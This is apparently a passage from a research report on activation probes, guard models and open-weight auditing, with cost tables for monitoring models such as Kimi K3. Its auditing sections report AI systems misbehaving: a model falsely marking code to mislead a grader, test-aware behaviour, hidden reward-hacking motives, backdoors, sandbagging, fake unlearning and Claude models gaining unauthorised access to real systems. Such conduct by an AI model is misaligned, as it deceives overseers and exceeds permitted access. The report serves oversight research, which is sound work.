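The tools work best in sequence. For example, a deployer worried about a new kind of fraud could use a few neurons or features to find a hundred suspicious sessions in its logs, then have a specialist label them. McKenzie and colleagues saw a noticeable improvement from 32 labelled examples, so a hundred might be enough to adapt a probe the deployer already has. The live server then runs only the probe, and the deployer can rent a separate machine for the heavier tools when it needs them.

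## What does activation monitoring cost?

A probe costs little to run on a model that the deployer already operates. In the most realistic benchmark so far, it reduced a busy server's throughput by about 5%. Building the probe and handling its alerts cost much more because both take people's time. A probe is far cheaper than a large language model that reads every conversation, but its cost advantage over a small guard model (a text classifier that anyone can download for free) is much less clear.

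Few sources give prices, so most of the dollar figures below are based on assumed hourly rates of $2.50 for an older GPU, $4 for an Nvidia B200, $60 for a reviewer, and $100 for an engineer or security specialist. Umans, a small inference provider, says in its account of serving Kimi K3 (*Kimi K3 from day zero*, 2026) that a newer B300 rents for about 1.4 times as much as a B200, which would be $5.60 an hour at the rate assumed here.

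### The probe's arithmetic

The Iris Cyber Probe takes about 688,000 operations per token. About 655,000 of these reduce Beam's activation from 5,120 numbers to 64 features, which takes 5,120 × 64 multiplications and about as many additions.

Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses 23 billion of them for each token. At two operations per parameter, that is 46 billion operations per token, and the probe adds about 0.0015% to that. More elaborate probes also add little computation. On a session of 41,000 tokens, the average length in the Iris test set, a probe with global attention needs about 30 times as much arithmetic as Iris, but this is only 0.05% of Beam's arithmetic.

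### Throughput and waiting time

The measured slowdown is more than 3,000 times what the arithmetic suggests. Alfano and colleagues served Beam on four B300s and ran the probe either on one of those four GPUs or on a fifth. With 64 users at once, they found:

| | No probe | Probe shares a GPU | Probe has its own GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Change in throughput | – | −4.8% | −0.6% |
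| Change in throughput per GPU | – | −4.8% | about −20% |
| Median time for a whole response | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

Operation counts leave out the time spent moving activations to the probe and scheduling its work. On a shared GPU, the probe also competes with the model for the GPU's resources. Each of the four GPUs holds a slice of every layer, so a delay on one delays the other three. Sharing a GPU also raised the median time to the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds, because the software withholds each token until its score arrives.

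The 0.6% loss is too small to distinguish from zero, because test runs without the probe differed from each other by up to 1.4%. About 0.8 points of the 4.8% loss come from measuring the shared set-up for slightly longer. But the loss was larger at some other loads, up to 8%.

The fifth GPU is poor value for a deployer with one server. It raises the hardware bill by 25% to recover about 4% of throughput, and responses still take 11% longer than with no probe. The probe needs so little computation that the GPU would be idle nearly all the time, so a deployer with several servers could probably share one scoring GPU among them, but Alfano and colleagues didn't test this.

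A 5% fall in throughput does no harm on a server with spare capacity, but it may matter a great deal to an inference provider, whose servers are busy. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes a safety check different from activation monitoring, which stops one user's request from reading another's cached data. Cloudflare says that a check's overhead determines whether it ships, and this one reduced throughput by 0.4 to 0.8%.

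The choice of serving tool can affect speed more than the probe does. Eager mode, which some of the tools described earlier require, can double or triple the time per token for a single user.

### Large text monitors

The text monitors in the Iris comparison read each session chunk by chunk. Alfano and colleagues estimate their computation like this:

operations = 2 × active parameters × (new input tokens + output tokens)

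"New" input leaves out text that the monitor has cached from an earlier call, which they put at 85% of the total. An average test session has about 41,000 tokens and 19 chunks. If the average chunk comes halfway through, the monitor receives about 380,000 input tokens over the session, of which 57,000 are new. The table counts only this input, and leaves out the policy prompt and the monitor's answers:

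| Monitor | Active parameters | Operations per session | Compared with Beam's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris probe | – | 28 billion | 0.0015% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8 billion (for input) | 0.9 quadrillion | About half |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 18 billion | 2 quadrillion | About the same |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 12 quadrillion | About six times |

A monitor that needs six times as much computation as the model it monitors is impractical to run on every session. Reading each session once, after it ends, takes less computation, but then the monitor can't interrupt the session.

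SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists Moonshot's prices for K3 as $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. Doubleword's *Kimi K3* offers new input at half that price if the customer can wait up to 24 hours. For a million sessions of average length, the input would cost:

| How K3 reads the sessions | Cost per million sessions |
|---|---|
| Every chunk, as it arrives | $270,000 |
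| Once per session, immediately | $120,000 |
| Once per session, overnight | $60,000 |

Long agent sessions are especially expensive to monitor with a second model. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach describes a session in which K3 built a website. It took 115 requests, and because an agent resends much of its context each time, the prompts totalled 13.64 million tokens. About 95% of them came from the cache, and the session cost $7.18. If a second copy of K3 had checked every request, with the same share of cached text, its input alone would have cost about $6. A probe would have had to score only about 0.8 million new tokens.

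### Small guard models

These comparisons flatter the probe, because a deployer doesn't have to use a model as large as K3. Guard models such as Meta's LlamaGuard are free to download, and many are small. This is how much computation a text monitor adds if it reads every token once:

| Text monitor | Beside an 8B model | Beside Beam | Beside Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 13% | 4% | 1% |
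| 8 billion parameters | 100% | 35% | 8% |

This costs less money than it might seem, because a guard model mostly processes input, which GPUs do much faster than generating output. If an 8-billion-parameter guard model processes 10,000 input tokens per second on an older GPU, a million sessions of 41,000 tokens each would take about 1,100 GPU-hours and cost $2,800. That is about one-fortieth of the price of processing the same sessions once as input to K3.

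The slowdown from a probe can cost more than running the guard model. Four B300s cost about $16,400 a month at the assumed price, so if they are fully loaded, a 5% slowdown wastes about $800 a month. A server like this might handle 100,000 sessions a month, and running the guard model on all of them could cost less than $300.

So a deployer shouldn't choose a probe over a small guard model just to save on computing. The separate classifier that Cunningham and colleagues' linear probe matched had 2% of the monitored model's parameters. Replacing such a classifier with a probe saves roughly 2% of the computation, and Iris reduced throughput by more than that when it shared a GPU. (Iris is a larger probe, and a separate classifier would have delays of its own, so this comparison is rough.)

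A probe still has advantages. It can score every token as the model generates it, and the deployer doesn't have to host and update a second model. It may also be more accurate, because a ready-made guard model follows its developer's policy rather than the deployer's. The deployer could fine-tune the guard model, but this takes the same kind of labelled examples as training a probe.

### Goodfire's prices

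In October 2026, Goodfire reported that its cyber monitors on Kimi K3 cost about $185 per million exchanges, compared with $5,420 for one text monitor and about $200,000 for another. Goodfire sells these monitors, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

Most of the $185 is probably the cost of running the probes on a live server. It can't include much human work, since it would pay for only three hours of a reviewer's time, and it is far more than the arithmetic alone would cost.

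The $185 figure is plausible on that reading. Umans measured K3 on one machine with eight B300s, using requests with 8,192 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 16 requests at a time, the machine generated 552 tokens per second. At $5.60 per GPU-hour, a million such requests would cost about $22,500 to serve, and $185 is 0.8% of that. That percentage is close to the slowdown Alfano and colleagues measured when Iris had its own GPU, though $185 wouldn't also pay for the extra GPU.

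The $200,000 is harder to explain, because it works out to 20 cents per exchange and K3 could read a request and answer of that size for less than 3 cents. The text monitor in Goodfire's comparison may have been a more expensive model, the exchanges may have been much longer, or the monitor may have read each one several times. A buyer should ask what explains the difference before relying on the thousandfold saving, and should also get a price for a small guard model.

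### Storing activations

A probe on a live server doesn't need to store activations, and its scores take up only a few bytes per token. A deployer might still want to keep the activations to train new probes or investigate incidents.

Storing the activations from one layer of Beam takes about 10 kilobytes per token (5,120 numbers at 2 bytes each), or 10 terabytes per billion tokens. Kimi K3's activations have 7,168 numbers, so storing one layer takes 14 terabytes per billion tokens, and storing all 93 layers takes 1.3 petabytes. Umans processes a trillion tokens a week across all its models, so storing even one vector of K3's size per token would take 14 petabytes a week.

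Keeping the text and recomputing activations when someone needs them is usually cheaper than storing them. Goodfire's stored activations from Kimi K2 Thinking came to 11 terabytes per billion tokens after compression. At an assumed cloud storage price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them costs $220 a month for each billion tokens. Recomputing them at the speed Goodfire achieved would take 160 GPU-hours, or about $640 at $4 an hour, so storage costs more after three months. Storage is cheaper for a deployer that expects to train many probes on the same conversations within a few weeks.

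### Labelling and building

Reflection AI's method uses several language model calls to label each chunk. With Kimi K3 as the judge and five calls per chunk, labelling 500 conversations of average length would cost about $700, again counting only input. Labelling the full Iris training set would cost about $75,000 with caching and over $300,000 without it.

Checking the labels by hand can cost more than producing them. A security specialist who spends three minutes on each of 500 chunks would take 25 hours, which costs $2,500 at $100 an hour.

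Engineering time is usually the largest cost. At the assumed rate, one engineer costs $16,000 a month. The same money would pay for 6,400 hours on an older GPU, enough to run a guard model for an hour a day for more than 17 years.

### Reviewing alerts

Anthropic's probe passed about 55,000 of every million queries to its second stage, and Iris at its 5% setting would flag a similar number per million sessions. Checking 55,000 alerts by hand at two minutes each would take about 1,800 hours, roughly one person's working year, and cost $110,000. Two minutes is only enough for a glance, and at the ten minutes assumed earlier, the same alerts would take more than 9,000 hours.

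A second-stage text monitor is much cheaper. Kimi K3 could read 55,000 sessions of average length for about $6,700. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms, as in the earlier example, reviewing the 600 or so remaining alerts at ten minutes each would cost $6,000. The actual cost could be higher, because long sessions are more likely to set off a false alarm and cost more to read.

Each further layer of review adds computation. OpenAI says its new monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's internal system has several layers of automated review behind its probes, and these layers probably use far more computation than the probes do.

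A serious incident can cost more than years of routine monitoring. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents cost about $400,000 in API credits. According to Hall and Thompson, METR also had to ask OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million tokens per minute to 400 million.

### Hardware for the largest models

All these figures are for deployers that already run the model. For a customer of a shared API, the largest cost of activation monitoring is usually moving to its own hardware.

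Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, so they don't quite fit on a machine with eight B200s, which has 1.54 terabytes of GPU memory. The smallest options are two such machines or one with eight B300s, which has 2.3 terabytes. Umans first ran K3 with vLLM on two B200 machines, but could safely serve only two agent sessions at once. A different set-up let the two machines handle many more sessions, but one B300 machine still generated about three times as much text per GPU.

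Umans recommends four B300 machines for production, with some processing prompts and others generating answers. SemiAnalysis notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 GPUs or similar chips. At $5.60 per GPU-hour, the monthly rent would be:

| Hardware for Kimi K3 | Monthly rent |
|---|---|
| One machine, 8 B300s | $33,000 |
| Umans' production set-up, 32 B300s | $131,000 |
| Moonshot's recommended minimum, 64 B300s | $262,000 |

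The smallest of these would pay for about 4,500 coding sessions like Dubach's through an API. A company with less traffic than that would spend more on hosting K3 than on using the API, even before paying anyone to maintain the machine. If it wants monitoring, it would do better to run a text monitor on its API traffic or choose a smaller model.

### Three rough budgets

The first example is a firm that runs an 8-billion-parameter model on one older GPU and handles 10,000 short sessions a month. It uses a simple probe with a 1% false-positive rate, and a person reviews every alert. An engineer builds the probe in a month, with a week of help from a specialist.

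The second firm runs Beam on four B300s and handles 100,000 sessions a month, each of 41,000 tokens. Its probe shares a GPU and sends 5.5% of sessions to Kimi K3, which leaves about 60 alerts for people to review. Building the probe takes four months of an engineer's time, one month of a specialist's and 5,000 labelled conversations.

The third is an inference provider that runs K3 on 32 B300s. At the speed Umans measured, these could handle about 6 million requests a month, each with 8,192 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The provider's second stage sends 0.05% of requests to human reviewers, as Anthropic's did. Three people spend six months building the probe, using as much labelled data as Reflection did.

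| | 8B model, one GPU | Beam, four GPUs | Kimi K3, 32 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs for the model, per month | $1,800 | $16,400 | $131,000 |
| Probe's slowdown, per month | Nothing, if the GPU has time to spare | $800 | $1,100 to $6,600 |
| Second-stage text monitor, per month | None | $700 | $9,300 |
| Human review at ten minutes per alert, per month | $1,000 | $600 | $31,000 |
| Building the probe, once | $20,000 | $87,000 | $360,000 |

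These budgets could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and building time is the least certain part. They leave out red teaming, retraining and keeping the serving tool up to date.

The first firm should try a guard model before it builds anything. If its sessions average 5,000 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter guard model could process a month's traffic in under two hours for less than $5. The firm would need a probe only if the guard model missed too much or raised too many false alarms, and if fine-tuning didn't help.

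For the second firm, monitoring adds about $2,100 a month, or 13% of its GPU bill. Having K3 read every session once would cost about $12,000 a month, so in less than a year the cascade would save enough to cover the cost of building the probe. A fine-tuned guard model as the first stage might save just as much, so the firm should test one on the same labelled data.

The provider's largest running cost is human review. The 0.05% rate comes from monitoring for weapons requests, and a cyber monitor would probably leave more alerts for people to review. The provider also has to do some engineering that a single-server deployer doesn't. If one machine processes the prompt and another writes the answer, and the probe keeps a running summary, the provider has to send that summary from the first machine to the second.

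But the provider can spread the building cost over far more traffic. In the first year, that cost comes to about 17 cents per session for the first firm, 7 cents per session for the second and half a cent per request for the provider.

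## Do open weights make a model easier to audit in practice?

Open weights make a model easier to audit, but so far mostly for reasons other than reading activations. In the largest published comparison, auditors did best with tools that work on text, and tools that read or change activations helped with only some models. The text tools need unusual control over the prompt, which anyone with the weights has. A deployer with the weights can also keep one version of a model indefinitely, retrain it, and compare the result with the original. But a download doesn't include the training data, the record of past incidents or the safeguards that a closed developer runs on its own servers.

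Auditing means investigating how a model tends to behave, usually before deployment, while monitoring means watching what it does in use. A monitor has to score every session quickly, but its builder has already decided what it should look for. An auditor often doesn't know what might be wrong with a model but can spend a week on it, so tools that are far too slow for live traffic can still be useful in an audit.

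### The argument for open weights

The argument that open weights help with auditing has four premises:

1. Anyone with the weights can read and change the model's activations.
2. The activations contain information that the model's text leaves out.
3. Existing tools can extract this information reliably.
4. Deployers have the means to use these tools, and a reason to.

The argument needs all four, and most of the published experiments concern whether the tools work.

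The claim about access is the safest, because even a customer of a shared API can download the weights and audit them on a rented machine. The customer still has to trust that the provider serves the same version.

Someone who runs an open-weight model can do more than read its activations. They can also write the first words of its answer, give it raw text outside the usual chat format, or fine-tune it. The developer of a closed model decides which of these its customers can do and what it gives to outside evaluators. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research. METR had ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff.

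### What the text leaves out

Anthropic's NLAs, which describe activations in words, provide some of the best evidence that activations contain information missing from the text. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's descriptions referred to misleading the grader, which the model never mentioned in its output. Someone reading the script carefully could have spotted the false statement but could not have seen the apparent reason for it.

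Auditors also want to know whether a model has recognised a test, because it may behave better when it has. Anthropic reports that in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs of such recognition in 16% of cases, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and below 1% on real conversations from Claude.ai.

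Nobody can check these figures directly, because there is no independent record of what the model had recognised. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made the test prompts more realistic, which should make recognition less likely, and the measured rate fell or stayed the same. They accept that asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test might work, but they prefer the NLA because the model could answer dishonestly or work out the answer only when asked.

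*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), an account of the Anthropic interpretability team's plans, argues that the text models write is becoming less informative. More capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so anyone who reads only the text may miss more problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that developers now have a more urgent need to improve and deploy monitors that read activations.

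Both models are closed, and both findings come from their developers. If open-weight models develop in the same way, a deployer that can read activations will have a growing advantage over one that can't. Good tools would then be more valuable, but the existing ones would be no better than they are now.

Training mistakes can also make written reasoning less trustworthy. If a model's training score depends on its written reasoning, the model can learn to write reasoning that scores well even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several cases in which Anthropic accidentally let Claude's reasoning affect its training score. One technical error went unnoticed for a long time and affected both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The deployer of an open-weight model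 can't easily tell from the weights whether the developer made the same mistake.

### Audits with and without internal access

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 ways of auditing the same 56 models. Each model was a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents describing it.

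The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour. The milder training taught a model to imitate evasive answers, and the stronger training also penalised confessions.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Each set-up got 16 attempts at each target. These are some of the results:

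| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | Gives the target raw text to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | Makes the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | Writes the start of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a vector to the activations that should make answers more honest | 22.3% |

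The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Without the helper, the same three tools did no better than chat, partly because the agent used them poorly. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

The best method that used text alone therefore beat every method that used activations. But the three leading tools all require control over the exact text that enters the model, including the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and an ordinary chat window doesn't give that control. Self-hosters always have it, while a closed developer's customers have it only if the API allows it. The result therefore supports open weights, but because they give control over the input rather than access to activations, which is the usual argument.

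The five tools that used activations were two kinds of steering, an SAE, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens converts an activation from the middle of the model into a guess at the next word. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. How well these tools did depended on how the target had learned its behaviour and how strongly it resisted confessing:

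| Target learned from | Training against confessions | Tools that use activations, on average | Text completion, with a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat | 86.6% |
| Conversations | Milder | About 34%, the same as chat | Modest gain over chat |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points below chat | 82.6% |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points below chat | At most 2.1 points above chat |

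Internal access helped only with targets that had the milder training, and nothing helped much with the hardest targets. This complicates the argument, because internal access should be most valuable when a model conceals something.

The tools often found relevant evidence that the agent then failed to use. For the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering was misleading because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

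In one case, an SAE helped the agent find a model's hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the text tools.

A deployer would probably find auditing harder than these rates suggest, because it would have to check ten guesses without knowing whether any was right. Fine-tuning for one narrow behaviour may also leave clearer traces than a problem that developed gradually throughout training. But a stronger auditor might make better use of the tools. Most of the researchers belong to Anthropic or its fellowship programme, but the models, training data and agent are public, so a deployer that can run a 70-billion-parameter model could repeat the work with an API key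 for Claude.

### Finding a hidden motive with an NLA

The most encouraging result for internal access comes from NLAs, which *AuditBench* didn't test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training). The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this.

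An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover what these odd habits had in common. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the activations and found references to known biases of reward models.

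This is a large improvement, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. Repeating the audit would help somewhat. If each run had an independent 12% chance of success, ten runs would have a 72% chance of producing at least one correct report. The deployer would still have to work out which reports were correct. The runs probably aren't independent, since they use the same tools on the same model.

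The NLA also had to be trained on the right layer. One trained on a layer just before the middle of the model picked up the motive, but one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through did not. The researchers knew from earlier work where to look, but an ordinary deployer wouldn't.

Agents that could search only the pretraining data also did well, often finding the invented documents almost immediately, and adding an NLA didn't help them. Earlier SAE-based audits of this model succeeded only when the SAE's own training text included the invented documents. Most open-weight models come without their training data, so their deployers can't search it or train an SAE on it.

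Some deployers can afford to use NLAs, even for a model that Anthropic's releases don't cover. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, not counting the preparatory stage. That is 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,400 at the rate assumed earlier for older GPUs. NLAs also seem to work on fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained for, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't study this carefully.

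### Comparing a model with its original

Many deployers use a model fine-tuned from a well-known open one. An auditor who has both sets of weights can concentrate on what changed. Anthropic compares this to the "diff" tools that let programmers review the 50 lines an update changed instead of reading a million. Customers of a closed model can compare only the answers of two versions.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. An auditor runs the same texts through both versions of the model and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The difference indicates the subject of the fine-tuning data, even though the texts are unrelated to it. An agent that could see these differences identified the subject significantly more accurately than agents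 that could only prompt the model.

*Watch the Weights* compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Suppose that subtracting the original weights in one layer from the fine-tuned ones leaves a matrix with the rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0). For an input (*x*, *y*), this matrix adds *x* × (0.6, 0.8) to the layer's output, so the new weights change the output only along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Real differences involve many directions, and a standard technique called singular value decomposition ranks them by the size of the change along each.

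The method then watches for activations that point along the largest of these directions, using cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *u*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*u*‖)

Here, *a* is the activation and *u* is the direction. The direction (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 1 with the activation (3, 4) and 0 with the activation (4, −3). An unusually high similarity suggests that the model is using something it learned in fine-tuning.

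This is especially useful against backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Chatting with the model is unlikely to reveal one, because the auditor would have to guess the trigger. *Watch the Weights* reports stopping, in the best case, 100% of attacks that use a backdoor to bypass a model's safeguards, with a false-positive rate below 1.2%. That could still mean up to 12,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. The method also needs a clean original for comparison, which wouldn't exist if the developer had put a backdoor into the first version it released.

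Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original to look for the ones responsible for the new behaviour. They tried this on models with backdoors, models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. The neurons they identified helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

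Deployers have good reason to want such checks. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that Microsoft researchers built a backdoor by editing a handful of neurons. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have millions of downloads.

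Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, by steering their activations. A direction from earlier Anthropic research on detecting backdoored models worked no better than random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a deployer wouldn't know the trigger. A deployer who can change a model's activations may therefore still be unable to repair it.

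### Hidden knowledge and hidden ability

Auditors can also use the weights to test claims about a model. Some developers try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning, and then check that it fails an exam on the subject. Shone and Dunlap used WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, to examine publicly available models that had supposedly forgotten how to carry out cyberattacks.

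When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to 25%, no better than guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of each answer. According to a Chinese news report on the work, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

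The activations helped explain why. In some models, text about cybersecurity set off a disruption that scrambled the rest of the computation. In others, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers, but the last layers suppressed it. For two of the unlearning methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In a few models, restoring several dozen of about 460,000 neurons recovered some answers.

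Comparing the answers' probabilities is the most useful part of this audit for a deployer, and the easiest. It requires only token probabilities, which a self-hosted model can always return, and no interpretability methods. The neuron analysis shows how the knowledge survived, but the deployer doesn't need it to decide against relying on the unlearning.

A related problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which one team prepared models and another tried to identify which were sandbagging. Neither text-based methods nor simple methods using activations could consistently distinguish sandbagging models from weak ones.

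Further training worked better. It reliably restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it also improved some honest ones. If a model's score rises from 40% to 70% after a little training, the model may have been hiding its ability, or it may just have learned something. A deployer can run this test on any open-weight model, but a closed model's customer can run it only if the developer offers fine-tuning.

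These results are only a rough guide, because the game involved ten models and a single auditing team, which couldn't repeat the exercise once it knew the answers. Taylor and colleagues therefore give no detection rates. They also warn that if a method finds a sandbagger once the researcher knows which models are sandbagging, this is not strong evidence that it would have worked in the game.

### Repeatable tests and outside checks

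Open weights also help auditors without requiring new tools. A deployer can keep the exact file it audited and use a checksum (a short code computed from the file) to confirm that nobody has changed it. If the model misbehaves a year later, an investigator can rerun the conversation on the same version. The developer of a closed model can change or retire it, which may make it hard for customers to reproduce an earlier result.

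Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but told it in the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward. It nearly always gave an even number. The effect depended on small details of the prompt and the sampling settings. The researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API, so an outsider with only API access could not have confirmed it.

An organisation that hosts its own model can also run as many tests as its hardware allows. Testing 13 set-ups on 56 models, with 16 runs each, takes more than 11,000 audits. An outside auditor sending that many adversarial prompts to a closed model would pay for every token and might trigger the developer's own misuse monitors.

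Because everyone downloads the same weights, one organisation's audit can help all the others. If 20 teams each had an independent 12% chance of finding a problem, there would be a 92% chance that at least one found it. But if all their tools had the same blind spot, every team could miss the same problem. The other organisations also benefit only if the team that finds the problem publishes its findings, and an audit of the public weights doesn't cover a deployer's private fine-tuned version.

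Researchers already repeat each other's work on open models. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) reports work on Llama and Qwen that turned out to resemble OpenAI's research on features linked to misalignment. The project released its code and SAEs. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an open-source replication of the model with the hidden motive, so outsiders can attempt a similar audit without access to Claude's weights.

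More tools are also becoming available. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens in *Circuits Updates*. The lens lists the concepts a model represents at a given layer. It estimates how a small change to an activation would affect what comes later, and averages this over many tokens. The new version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that produce poor readings. The code and ready-made lenses are public, with a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that a deployer could run on a single large GPU. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

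### What a download leaves out

Open weights let an auditor study the trained model, but not its training data. The NLA's output only suggested why Claude had answered in Russian, and Anthropic needed the training data to confirm the explanation. An outside auditor of an open-weight model could find a similar explanation but usually couldn't check it against the training data. A few developers, including the developer of Olmo, publish their training data, which makes their models much easier to investigate.

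A download also doesn't include a record of what the model has done elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) discussed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic attributed these, and a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm while pursuing a narrow task. The company's *Alignment* page also lists an October report on unintended actions in Anthropic's evaluations and internal use.

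The developer of a closed model can collect such cases because the model runs on servers it controls. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see what happens on its users' machines. If a model deletes files at one company, the developer and other companies will learn of it only if somebody reports it. An auditor who knew about the incident would know what to test for, which is often the hardest part of an audit.

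Open weights also come without the safeguards that a developer runs outside the model. The classifiers that check requests to Claude for weapons-related content are separate programs, so releasing Claude's weights wouldn't release the classifiers. For Claude's use within Anthropic, the contents of the company's *Risk Report* (2026) list automated review of past sessions, isolated environments, classifiers that block actions, and human review of code changes. An organisation that hosts its own model has to build or buy equivalents.

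### Inspecting a model or trusting its developer

A bank could run an open-weight model and never audit it, or pay for a closed model and never see how its developer monitors it. The bank's position would differ in several ways:

| | Self-hosted open-weight model | Closed model through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Who can look inside | The bank, or anyone it hires | The developer, and outsiders it admits |
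| Who monitors live traffic for misuse | Nobody, unless the bank arranges it | The developer |
| Who can measure how well the monitors work | The bank, for monitors it runs | The developer |
| How a serious flaw gets fixed | Each deployer has to act | The developer can fix it for every customer |

Customers of a closed model are protected without doing anything, but they have to trust the developer about how good the protection is. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview because they could aid misuse or reveal commercial secrets. An internal team could read those passages, but customers couldn't. METR wrote its own summary of Mythos 5.1 and let Anthropic review and edit it before METR approved the final text.

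Closed developers can let selected outsiders see more than this, and sometimes more than they could learn from the weights. METR's first observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 also came from API access and some information from Anthropic. METR (2026) refers readers to a later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, for which METR had much more internal information. This access can cover how the company uses its models and what has gone wrong, information that doesn't come with downloaded weights. But the developer decides who gets it, and an ordinary customer can't ask for the same.

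The developer's monitors may also target different risks from the ones that worry a customer. A classifier for weapons requests won't detect a model giving the bank's clients poor advice or flattering them into bad decisions. The customer has to test for risks like these itself, whether the model is open or closed. With a closed model, it mostly has to test through chat, which found the hidden behaviour in about a third of the *AuditBench* runs.

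A text-based audit mainly needs somebody to check the results, because automated agents can do most of the prompting. If each of the ten guesses takes half an hour to check, one run costs about $500 in staff time, at the $100 an hour assumed earlier for a specialist. More ambitious audits, which involve training an NLA or comparing neurons, take skills that few deployers have.

The incentive to audit also depends on the model. A company that runs an unmodified copy of a popular model may reasonably leave the deeper work to researchers, since their findings would apply to its copy too. A company that has downloaded a little-known fine-tuned version from a stranger has a much stronger reason to audit it, because nobody else may ever examine that model and the original weights are usually available for comparison.

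## Who monitors open-weight models today, and who is best placed to?

Companies that develop their own models do most of the documented activation monitoring. Rakuten appears to be the only named deployer with a system in production, and that system reads the activations of a separate model, not the one that answers customers. Inference providers are best placed to watch for the most serious misuse of popular open-weight models, because they already run the inference engine and can spread the cost of a probe over many customers. Deployers need to set the rules for everything else, because they know better what their own users should be doing. Nobody can monitor a person who downloads the weights and runs the model alone.

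### Documented use and products on offer

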